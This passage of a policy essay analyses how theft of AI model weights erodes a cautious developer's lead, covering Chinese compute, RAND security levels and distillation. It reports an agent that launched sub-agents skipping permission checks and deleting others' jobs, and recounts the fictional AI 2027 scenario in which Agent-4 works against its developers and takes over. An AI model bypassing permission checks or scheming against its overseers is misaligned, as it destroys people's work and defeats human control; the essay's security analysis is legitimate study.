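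The Soviet Union spent most of the remaining four years on industrial work. It had to find and refine uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. Its first experimental reactor started in December 1946 and its first production reactor in June 1948. Uranium was scarce, and more information about the bomb could not make up for that. Soviet scientists also had to check what the spies sent, because their political leaders feared disinformation.

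A bomb design, like an algorithmic secret, is a set of instructions for making something. Weights are more like a finished bomb that the thief could duplicate on any suitable machine. Stealing weights should therefore save more time at first than stealing a bomb design did. But compute is like the uranium and the reactors, and a thief without it faces a similar delay before it can make full use of the weights.

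These figures are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and they come from a single case in which a powerful state gave the project the highest priority. The Soviet Union also had capable physicists working on a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951. A thief without such people would have gained less from the same documents and had more trouble improving on them.

### The gap after a theft

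The arithmetic of leads can be extended to theft, though this is again a deliberate simplification and doesn't come from a published model. Suppose the gap is zero on the day of the theft. If the leader continues at its ordinary rate and the follower progresses at r times that rate, the leader is (1 − r) × t months ahead after t months. If the leader stops, it is r × t months behind.

The table applies this to a leader that had a four-month lead before the theft.

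| Position after four months | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, and the leader carries on | 2.8 months ahead | Level |
| Theft, and the leader pauses | 1.2 months behind | 4 months behind |
| No theft, and the leader pauses | 2.8 months ahead | Level |

A leader that pauses straight after a theft falls behind at once, whatever the thief's speed, but a slow thief does not get far ahead. If the thief moves at 0.3 times the leader's speed (r = 0.3), the leader closes the gap by 0.7 months for each month it works after the pause, and catches up in about seven weeks. If they move at the same speed (r = 1), the leader never catches up unless the thief slows down.

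The leader could also pause later. A theft by a thief with r = 0.3 would delay a four-month pause by seven weeks, the time the leader needs at its ordinary pace to build a just-sufficient lead of 1.2 months. The delay rises steeply with the thief's speed, to four months at r = 0.5 and three years at r = 0.9.

Postponing a pause is also dangerous, because a company that planned to stop when its next system might be unsafe may have to build that system to regain its lead. If the stolen model is dangerous, the thief has a dangerous system from the first day, even if it improves the model slowly. The formula measures only which developer is ahead, and the thief would still have the copy even if the company had a long lead.

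It also assumes that a theft erases the leader's lead and that the thief goes no faster afterward. These assumptions err in opposite directions. The leader usually keeps a small lead, because the thief needs time to get the model running and the leader is developing a successor. But the thief may speed up by using the stolen model for research, so an estimate of r from before the theft could be too low.

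### How fast could a Chinese thief go?

Much of the concern about theft involves China, where the strongest followers have capable researchers but less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. But the American share is divided among competing companies, so r depends on how one Chinese project compares with one American company.

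Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) supports a similar figure, since a tenth of the 15 million worldwide is 1.5 million.

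OpenAI had about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so all of China had roughly as much compute as one leading American company.

The next table converts these figures into rough values of r, with OpenAI as the leader. The first row divides China's compute equally among its six leading AI firms. The second assumes that half of it is available to a national project, as in *AI 2027*, where the rest is used for other work or too scattered to use. Nobody knows exactly how research speed depends on compute, so the table gives r for two possible relationships.

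| Chinese project | Compute compared with OpenAI's | r if speed is proportional to compute | r if speed rises with its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six equal companies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| National project with half of China's compute | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| National project with all of it | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, if a single Chinese company stole the weights, the leader could rebuild its lead fairly quickly. A theft by a government that then pooled the country's chips would be much more serious, and the same government that has the spies to steal the weights could also order the pooling.

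A determined thief could do better than the table suggests. OpenAI spent about half its compute on research and training in 2025 and used the rest to serve customers. A national project with no customers could use all its compute for research and training, and with 1 million H100-equivalents it would have had slightly more compute for that work than OpenAI.

More recent figures suggest the opposite. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, and China will find it hard to keep up. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chip-maker Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. If China's supply grows this slowly, r will fall from year to year, and a theft in 2028 would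 close the gap for less time than the same theft in 2026.

Good ideas can still make up for a shortage of chips, as the American companies show. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts Anthropic well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, though probably above 1 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026, Anthropic had tied with OpenAI and then passed it on Artificial Analysis's index. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but did not lead on that index, although only part of this compute was available to its AI researchers.

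### Why compute matters more when AI does the research

A company with few chips can compete today by hiring better researchers. Once AI systems do most of the research, the number of researchers will depend on the number of chips. Two developers with the same model, whether they built it or stole it, will have equally good AI researchers, but the one with twice the compute can run twice as many.

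In the scenario *AI 2027*, the developer of a model called Agent-3 uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, partly because compute for experiments is limited. A later model runs as 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed, and they spend much of their time short of chips to test their ideas.

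A thief with half the leader's compute would thus have half as many AI researchers and experiments. Its AI could look for ways to do more with fewer chips, but so could the leader's. This reasoning is plausible but untested, since no developer has yet handed over its research to AI. It also assumes that neither side finds a much more efficient method that the other lacks. Many copies of the same model may be less likely than a mixed group of people to find such a method, or they may find many that people have missed.

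Better security for weights preserves a developer's lead, while export controls on chips slow a follower's efforts to close that lead or build on a stolen model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and notes that the US government limits China's supply. Anthropic has a safety argument for this view, but also a commercial interest in it, because it competes with Chinese developers.

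Chips are smuggled past the export controls, and nobody knows how many. Epoch's estimate for the total through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. In its trade data, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. On the median estimate, perfect enforcement would have cut China's compute by about a third and lowered a proportional follower's r from 0.6 to 0.4. After a theft, the leader would then have to wait less than three months, instead of six, before it could pause for four months without being overtaken.

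Export controls would not limit another American company that stole the weights. It might have as many chips as its victim, in which case r would be close to 1. But it would risk prosecution and losing its customers and staff, which a foreign intelligence service need not worry about.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* is the most detailed account of how a theft might change a cautious company's choices. Its events are fictional, so it is not evidence that they will happen, but it is useful for checking whether the steps in such an account are consistent with each other. In the scenario, the leading American company is OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one is DeepCent. The web version puts OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind at the start.

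| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | In the lead | About six months behind |
| February 2027 | Has Agent-2 and twice DeepCent's compute | Receives the stolen Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Has 20 per cent of the world's compute; AI multiplies research speed by 25 | Two months behind, with 10 per cent of the world's compute; AI multiplies research speed by 10 |
| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | Has 50 per cent of the world's compute after taking over rivals' chips | About level |

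China's spies and hackers expect to manage the theft only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They are right. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The US government responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The theft therefore narrows the gap between the rivals and makes them more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both changes lead developers to cut back on safety.

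In the scenario, DeepCent is running at half OpenBrain's pace by August, mainly because it is short of compute. If it had been at half speed since February, the formula would put it three months behind after six months. The scenario's figure of two months is compatible with this. OpenBrain speeds up during the period, so it takes more than three months to make the first half of its progress, and a follower that has made half as much progress is less than three months behind. DeepCent's last spy also passes on the designs of the next two models.

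The theft also makes DeepCent OpenBrain's nearest rival, two months behind. In July, the other American companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Without the theft, OpenBrain would have led its nearest American competitor by about six months, and probably led DeepCent by more, since DeepCent was falling behind on algorithms.

This matters in the autumn, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up America's lead. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, OpenBrain returns to a safer design.

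By the arithmetic above, a developer with a two-month lead over a half-speed rival can stop completely for four months before the rival catches up. OpenBrain loses its lead sooner because it also gives up Agent-4, which multiplied the speed of research by about 70, and spends October training a replacement that at first multiplies it by only 20. The four-month figure applies only if the leader keeps its existing models. If safety work shows that the newest model must be scrapped, the leader also loses the months it spent building that model.

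In this ending, the US government gives OpenBrain most of the compute of five other American companies. With five times DeepCent's compute, OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again, which it can do because DeepCent's r is low and no second theft succeeds.

According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, the theft keeps China close to parity, and the resulting race gives both countries a reason to cut corners on safety. The scenario does not establish that the theft determines the outcome, since both endings follow from the same theft and two more votes the other way would have changed the result. Some of the company's leaders also wanted to believe that the problem was minor, and they might have wanted to believe this even with a six-month lead.

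### When slowing down costs the leader nothing

So far, we have assumed that the follower makes progress through its own work. If it instead gets nearly all its progress from the leader, it slows down when the leader does, and the leader keeps its lead.

Greenblatt and Larsen make this exception in their roadmap. They think slowing down early has basically no downside if security is poor, China's own progress is slow and the American companies can coordinate. Under a policy they call "China match", the companies could proceed only as fast as China would by default, which would give them more time before the handover to AI. The companies might still use any remaining lead to pause at the end.

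In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo tentatively proposes that frontier companies be required to use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and training, compared with perhaps half now. He says he has not worked out the details. The change could slow American progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to catch up only a little, because so much of its progress comes from the United States through public example, leaks, spying and distillation. He argues that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI.

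Suppose a follower makes r months of progress a month through its own work and gets the rest from the leader's new ideas, so that it keeps pace while the leader moves at its ordinary rate. If the leader pauses, those new ideas stop, and the follower progresses only at r. A four-month pause then shortens the leader's lead by less than two weeks if r = 0.1, and not at all if r = 0.

If the leader slows to half speed instead, a follower with r = 0.3 gets half as much help as before. The follower then moves at 0.65 of the leader's ordinary rate, so it gains 0.15 months on the leader each month. A four-month lead would last more than two years. If the follower worked independently at full speed, the same lead would last eight months.

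For the slowdown to be this cheap, several things must be true.

- The follower's own research must be slow, and it must be unable to speed it up by spending more.
- Every company it learns from must slow down. If only Anthropic did, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.
- The follower must have little left to copy. If it is four months behind because it takes four months to absorb each advance, it can go on catching up for four months after the leader stops. It cannot overtake, but it can use up the lead that the leader wanted to keep for after the pause.
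- It must not already have an AI system that can do the research itself.

Theft matters to the last condition because a stolen AI researcher keeps working after the leader stops, while leaked ideas help a follower only as long as they keep coming. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent loses its last spy by August and has to train its own models, yet it still moves at half OpenBrain's pace. A slowdown that would have given up little of OpenBrain's lead in 2026 would now give up much more. A cautious leader therefore has a reason to protect its weights even if it cannot keep its ideas secret.

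Poor security does not help the leader, although it is one of the roadmap's conditions. Against a follower with r = 0.1, a secure leader gains 3.6 months by working for four months, while a leaky leader gains nothing. If either leader stops for four months instead, it loses 0.4 months. The leaky leader gives up less by stopping, but only because it would have gained nothing by continuing.

Researchers could test how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. If American progress speeds up and Chinese developers stay the same number of months behind without a matching increase in compute, they are probably copying. If they fall further behind, more of their progress is their own. Researchers could also check whether Chinese companies independently made advances that American companies had long kept secret, and how often Chinese papers contain ideas that appear in American models only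 later.

The available evidence is consistent with followers depending on the leading developers, but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek produced a capable reasoning model four months after OpenAI demonstrated one, and it could have done so by following OpenAI's example or by finishing work already under way. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of America's compute, which would be surprising if they had to discover everything themselves. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies, but he acknowledges that there is little transparency about spying. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short and partial to show whether its followers slowed down with it.

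### A theft that the leader does not notice

Unless a company discovers that its weights were copied and changes its plans, it will keep relying on a lead it no longer has.

The company in the opening case has a four-month lead and expects to still be one month ahead after a six-month pause, because its rival moves at half its speed. If the rival copies the weights just before the pause and nobody notices, the company will instead be three months behind when it restarts. This error always equals the stolen lead, so the companies that thought they had the most time for safety overestimate their lead the most.

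The company may not discover the theft during the pause either. A rival that sells the stolen model reveals the theft, but one that uses it only for research can keep it hidden. Outsiders would see the rival making unusually fast progress, which it could attribute to a good idea or a new data centre.

Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a theft can be more dangerous if the leader knows about it, although this result does not appear in their paper. In the example where the chance of disaster was 40 per cent before the theft, disaster becomes almost certain if the leader knows that the gap has closed. If only the thief knows, the leader keeps to its planned safety level of 0.6 and the thief can win with a level just below that, so the chance of disaster remains about 40 per cent.

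This assumes that the thief fears disaster as much as its victim does and takes as many precautions as it can. An incautious thief would deploy at once, before the leader had finished its safety work. Hiding the theft from the leader would avoid a panic if both rivals were careful, but if the thief were careless, it would only keep the leader from responding.

A thief who goes undetected can also steal later models. OpenBrain regains a lead after the theft of Agent-2 because it detects the transfer and closes most of its outside connections, which forces DeepCent to develop its own successors. If a thief can copy each new model as the leader finishes it, the thief catches up every time, and its shortage of compute no longer gives the leader a lasting advantage.

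## How well are the weights protected, and what would better protection cost?

If a single theft of its model weights can erase a company's lead, the company needs to know who could steal them and what it would take to prevent that. Most discussions of weight security use RAND's (2024) scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from government national security bodies. They listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups.

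| Group | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Makes the company's machines follow the attacker's instructions, usually through a software flaw |
| Existing credentials | 4 | Gets hold of a real user's login |
| The access control system | 4 | Breaks the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing security | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
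| AI-specific routes | 5 | Attacks AI software, or reconstructs a model from its answers |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that have no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters buildings or tampers with equipment, up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier's products or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants employees |

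Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations. The AI-specific group includes distillation, which imitates a model without copying its weights and so is not weight theft in the sense used here.

The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. If a class scored above 1 on a route, RAND included defences against that route in the security level meant to stop that class.

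| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies that can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
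| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same few states, when they put their best resources into one target |

These levels describe operations rather than countries. SL4 is meant to stop a state that treats an AI company as one target among a hundred. If the same state decides that it must have that company's weights, stopping it requires SL5. The theft in *AI 2027*, whose timing China's leaders debate, would also require SL5 to stop.

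Eight of the 38 routes are realistic only for attackers in the top two classes, so a company could defend itself perfectly against criminals and still be exposed to those eight. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. Even the best network security is little help if there is a forgotten copy of the weights on another machine or an engineer takes a bribe.

The scores also refer to a single attempt, but a determined state can make many. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

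### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

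According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

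RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals. A company that excludes the more sophisticated insiders from the threats it plans to stop is therefore aiming slightly below SL3, which fits the Financial Times' rating. But that rating may not be fully independent of Anthropic's own account, because anyone assessing the company would presumably have looked at what it says about itself.

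Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave its systems, a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, and a block on unapproved programs. It redacted caveats about six of them from the public version and did not say which six. Outsiders therefore know roughly what Anthropic has installed but not how well it works.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It rents computing power from more and more providers, some of which take security less seriously than others. Attackers benefit from better AI faster than defenders do. As Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

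The weights that need protecting include those of models that nobody outside the company can use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) discusses an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and which Anthropic does not plan to release. He thinks its theft would be extremely bad and that protections are inadequate if they don't cover theft by states. A thief who took such a model would gain more than the published gaps between companies suggest. Outsiders would also find it harder to recognise a stolen model that they had never seen.

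Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in their replies to the Financial Times, as reported in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state threats and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security. OpenAI said the security of its models was a core priority and it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

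OpenAI had been tightening its security for at least two years by then. Babel's *FT*, a summary of an earlier Financial Times article from July 2025, describes fingerprint scanners on some rooms, computers kept off the internet, and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. Staff working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also "in the tent" before discussing it in shared office areas. If the December 2026 rating is right, these measures brought the company no higher than the security level meant to stop criminals and insiders.

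The Financial Times' ratings do not cover Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop a determined state, which implies that these three cannot either, but Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' defences and looks better if they share its weakness. RAND warns that companies have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services use state power against organisations at home, so a Chinese company could probably not keep its unpublished weights from the Chinese government, whatever it spent on security.

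### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

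Both leaks were weight thefts as defined here, because someone copied the weights without the developer's consent. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to a break-in at a company that was trying to keep its best model secret. In both leaks, the developer had already given the files to outsiders. RAND accordingly treats a model running on another organisation's premises as a separate environment that needs its own protection.

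Thieves have taken AI secrets other than model weights. In 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. OpenAI had told its employees about the breach but not the public.

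In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. This was unauthorised use of a model, not theft of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed off the route the same day.

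Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that looked at the physical sites, claimed in 2025 that all of the country's leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage, partly because they depend on components made in China. Its account relied heavily on unnamed sources. The claim is a reason to inspect the data centres, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen weights from them.

### Why the lack of known cases proves little

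The more likely a company is to discover a theft, the more confident it can be that its defences work when it finds no sign of one.

Suppose you thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a state had already stolen a leading company's weights. If four in five such thefts became public, hearing of none would lower your estimate to about 8 per cent. If one in ten became public, your estimate would fall only to about 28 per cent.

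If a state stole model weights, the theft would probably stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most hacking groups of this kind go undiscovered for years. A thief who wants the model for research has good reason to stay quiet, unlike the person who posted LLaMA online. Victims do too, since a theft embarrasses them in front of customers and investors.

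Anthropic's risk report includes an example of how patchy detection can be inside a well-funded company. An employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people, which alerted the company. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A thief would try to avoid such visible damage, though Anthropic's separate controls on outgoing data might well catch someone copying several terabytes.

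The policy framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 classes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). If the law required every developer to report such incidents, a lack of reported thefts could be better evidence that none had occurred, because victims could no longer hide the thefts they knew about, although those they had not noticed would still go unreported.

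The best published Chinese models have stayed months behind the American frontier on hacking, which is also some indirect evidence against a large undetected theft. The lag would be odd if Chinese companies had the newest American weights and were free to sell them. But it doesn't rule out a careful theft, because an intelligence service could keep a stolen model for itself, and a company could use one only to help its researchers.

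### What SL4 and SL5 would require

Higher security levels protect the weights mostly by reducing the number of ways to reach them. RAND's benchmarks contain dozens of measures, and the table lists a few that show how the requirements increase at higher levels.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave | A completely separate network, except for models in production use |
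| How staff use the weights | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialised hardware | With someone supervising every visit |
| Suppliers | About as secure as the company itself | Strict lists of permitted software; audited hardware code | Products made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A company at SL4 needs more layers of defence because attackers may know about flaws that nobody else does. It has to assume that a state can get through any one barrier, so another must be in place to stop it. It also stops trusting software and general-purpose machines with the most critical checks and builds those checks into hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

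The limit on outgoing data relies on weights being much larger than answers. At 1 gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a 10-terabyte model, like the one in *AI 2027*, in less than three hours. Suppose instead that the company's hardware limits outgoing data to the roughly 600 gigabytes a day it needs to serve 100 billion words of answers. Even a thief who could use a tenth of that capacity would need five and a half months to copy the model. By then the company would probably have a better one, so the theft would reduce its lead much less.

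RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful. The example suggests why they might differ. A limit high enough for a busy public service also lets a patient thief take the weights out slowly, and the larger the service, the less the limit delays the theft.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits authorised access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would reduce the disagreement, because most people who work with a model need to run it but not to read its weights. The experts agreed more readily on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it.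 They expected it to be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

They disagreed most about the top of the scale. A few thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, even a company that spends years reaching SL5 could not stop such a state from stealing its weights. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but says only that one could "plausibly" claim this of SL5.

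RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A model that serves the public needs an internet connection, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend such a system against a determined and capable state. Someone would first have to develop the equipment, including sealed devices that run a model without exposing its weights, and RAND expected some of that work to take years. A company that wants SL5 protection during a pause planned for the year after next would need to have started already.

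Ideas are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to algorithmic secrets and found 44 routes by which they could leak. People can reveal secrets in conversation, and the study's participants rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only part of the whole. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

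A developer could reasonably set a higher security level for its weights than for its algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as an example, SL4 for the weights and SL2 for the insights. By their estimate, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that stole the past year's insights would need only about a third as much compute to match that performance. That is a large gain, but the rival would still have to train the model.

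### Security uses up lead too

Isolating systems and limiting how many people have access to them slows down research. Rosen told the Financial Times that the changes the two companies need could delay the development of their models, and RAND says that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity than the levels below it. The experts' estimates of what such measures would cost varied widely, so the figures below are only illustrative.

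Suppose better security slows a company by a fraction k. The company then loses 12k months of lead each year, however fast the follower is. Suppose the same measures also reduce the yearly chance of theft by p, and a theft would wipe out a lead of L months. The measures then save an average of pL months of lead a year. The loss and the saving are equal when k = pL/12.

If security cuts the chance of theft by 50 percentage points, a company with a four-month lead breaks even when security slows it by about 17 per cent, and one with a seven-week lead breaks even at about 7 per cent. By this measure, security is worth less to companies with shorter leads, which is awkward because the leading companies seem to have short leads over each other. The formula also understates what security is worth to everyone else, since it counts only the lead and omits the harm a thief could do with a dangerous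 model.

A company that slows down to protect its weights from one rival may lose its lead to another. For example, an American company may worry about theft by China while its nearest competitor is another American company seven weeks behind. If it accepts the 17 per cent slowdown and its competitor takes no such measures, it loses first place in under ten months.

How much lead a company loses to security depends partly on timing. Precautions that slow capability research don't reduce the lead any further while the company has stopped that research anyway. A company could therefore build the isolated facilities in advance and move its newest model into them when it reaches the stopping point that Greenblatt and Larsen describe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise companies that may eventually need the highest security levels to plan the slow parts now (buildings, staff vetting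 and supplier checks), even if the full system is years away.

The measures would also slow safety research during the pause. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need more direct access to its weights than people who only ask it questions, and outside reviewers would find it harder to get access. If strict security made safety work a quarter slower, a six-month pause would yield four and a half months' worth of work. The company would have to make the pause longer, prepare better tools for use inside the secure network, or accept less safety research.

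### The case for government help

A company can buy guards and better software, but it can't easily find out which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has penetrated. Governments have classified information about such threats and people experienced in fighting them, and they can vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can. For reasons like these, RAND thinks reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

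Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies. According to Gupta, she said they could do a lot more and that the government should require it. The two proposals are compatible, because the government can provide protection that the companies cannot buy and also require them to adopt measures they would not otherwise pay for.

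Compulsion matters because one company's security does little good if its competitors remain insecure. Suppose four American companies have models of similar ability, and a foreign service has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights of each. If the four attempts are independent, the service has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If one company lowers its own risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls only to 50 per cent. If all four do, it falls to 8 per cent. A common rule that slowed every American company equally would also address the worry of the company with a seven-week lead, because none would fall behind the others, though they would all still lose time to foreign developers.

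Government involvement does not guarantee secrecy, however. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches. Closer ties to the security services could also lead officials to see AI as a weapon and a rival's progress as a threat, which would raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. An agency that helps guard the weights will also be well placed to ask to use them.

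### Does better security make the race worse?

Protecting weights may push developers to race harder. If nobody can steal a finished model, the developer that finishes first keeps its advantage, so everyone has more reason to hurry and less reason to spend on safety. If the weights were bound to leak, there would be little point in spending billions to be two months ahead. Gan's model partly supports this reasoning, because companies in it slow down if all of them have to publish their findings at once.

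The usual reply is that only developers willing and able to steal insecure weights will get them, and those developers are unlikely to be the most careful. Good security could also ease the pressure to race, as Ladish and Heim expected.

Gan's formula allows a rough comparison of the two effects, although Gan does not apply it to theft. With three companies, each will wait a month only if the delay removes at least about 8.3 percentage points of hazard. If the prospect of theft halved the value of the prize and changed nothing else at stake, this threshold would fall to about 5.8 points, and the companies would be more willing to wait. But if the thief then joined the race as a fourth company, the threshold would rise to 8.5. The extra competitor would cancel the benefit of the smaller prize, and one more developer could cause a catastrophe.

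The result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured, and changing them can favour either side.

| Question | Security makes things worse if | Security makes things better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets leaked weights? | Everyone does, so nobody can profit from being first | One rival does, and keeps them secret |
| Why do rivals race? | They want a prize that theft would reduce | They would go fast anyway, or they fear being overtaken |
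| Could the thief compete? | It lacks the chips to do much with a copy | It has enough chips to join the race |
| How careful is the thief? | As careful as the leader | Less careful |
| What does the leader do with a secure lead? | It keeps racing, or deploys carelessly | It spends the lead on safety |

The evidence on the first four questions leans towards stronger security. A state that steals a model for its own research will not share it. OpenAI and Anthropic have been racing hard even though they can't protect their weights from states, so the fear of theft evidently hasn't made winning worthless to them. They might race even harder if they felt their weights were safe. China has fewer chips than the United States, but a national project there could have enough to compete with one American company. Any thief lacks much of the knowledge that made the original developer cautious.

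The last question is more open, because security protects whichever company owns the model. If a careless company were in the lead, secure weights would help it stay ahead of more careful rivals. Those rivals would probably not have stolen its model anyway, so they would lose little directly, but they would have to overcome a larger and more durable lead through their own work. Security also gives the leader no reason to slow down. It lets a company that has decided to use its lead for safety work do so without suddenly losing that lead to theft, which is valuable only if such a company is ahead.

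## How else can less careful developers catch up or deploy first?

Good security keeps a rival from getting the leader's weights, but the rival can still learn from the leader's products, publications and employees. It can also release a weaker model while the leader is still testing a better one. Distillation is the best-documented of these routes.

### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model (the student) collects many prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model (the teacher). It usually does this through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on its developer's servers. The student's developer saves the answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to predict the rest piece by piece.

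Distillation through an API copies much less than theft does. In the original method, from 2015, the student model learned to match the probability the teacher model gave to every possible next word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that an API does not reveal enough for that. Outsiders see only the words the teacher chose in response to their prompts.

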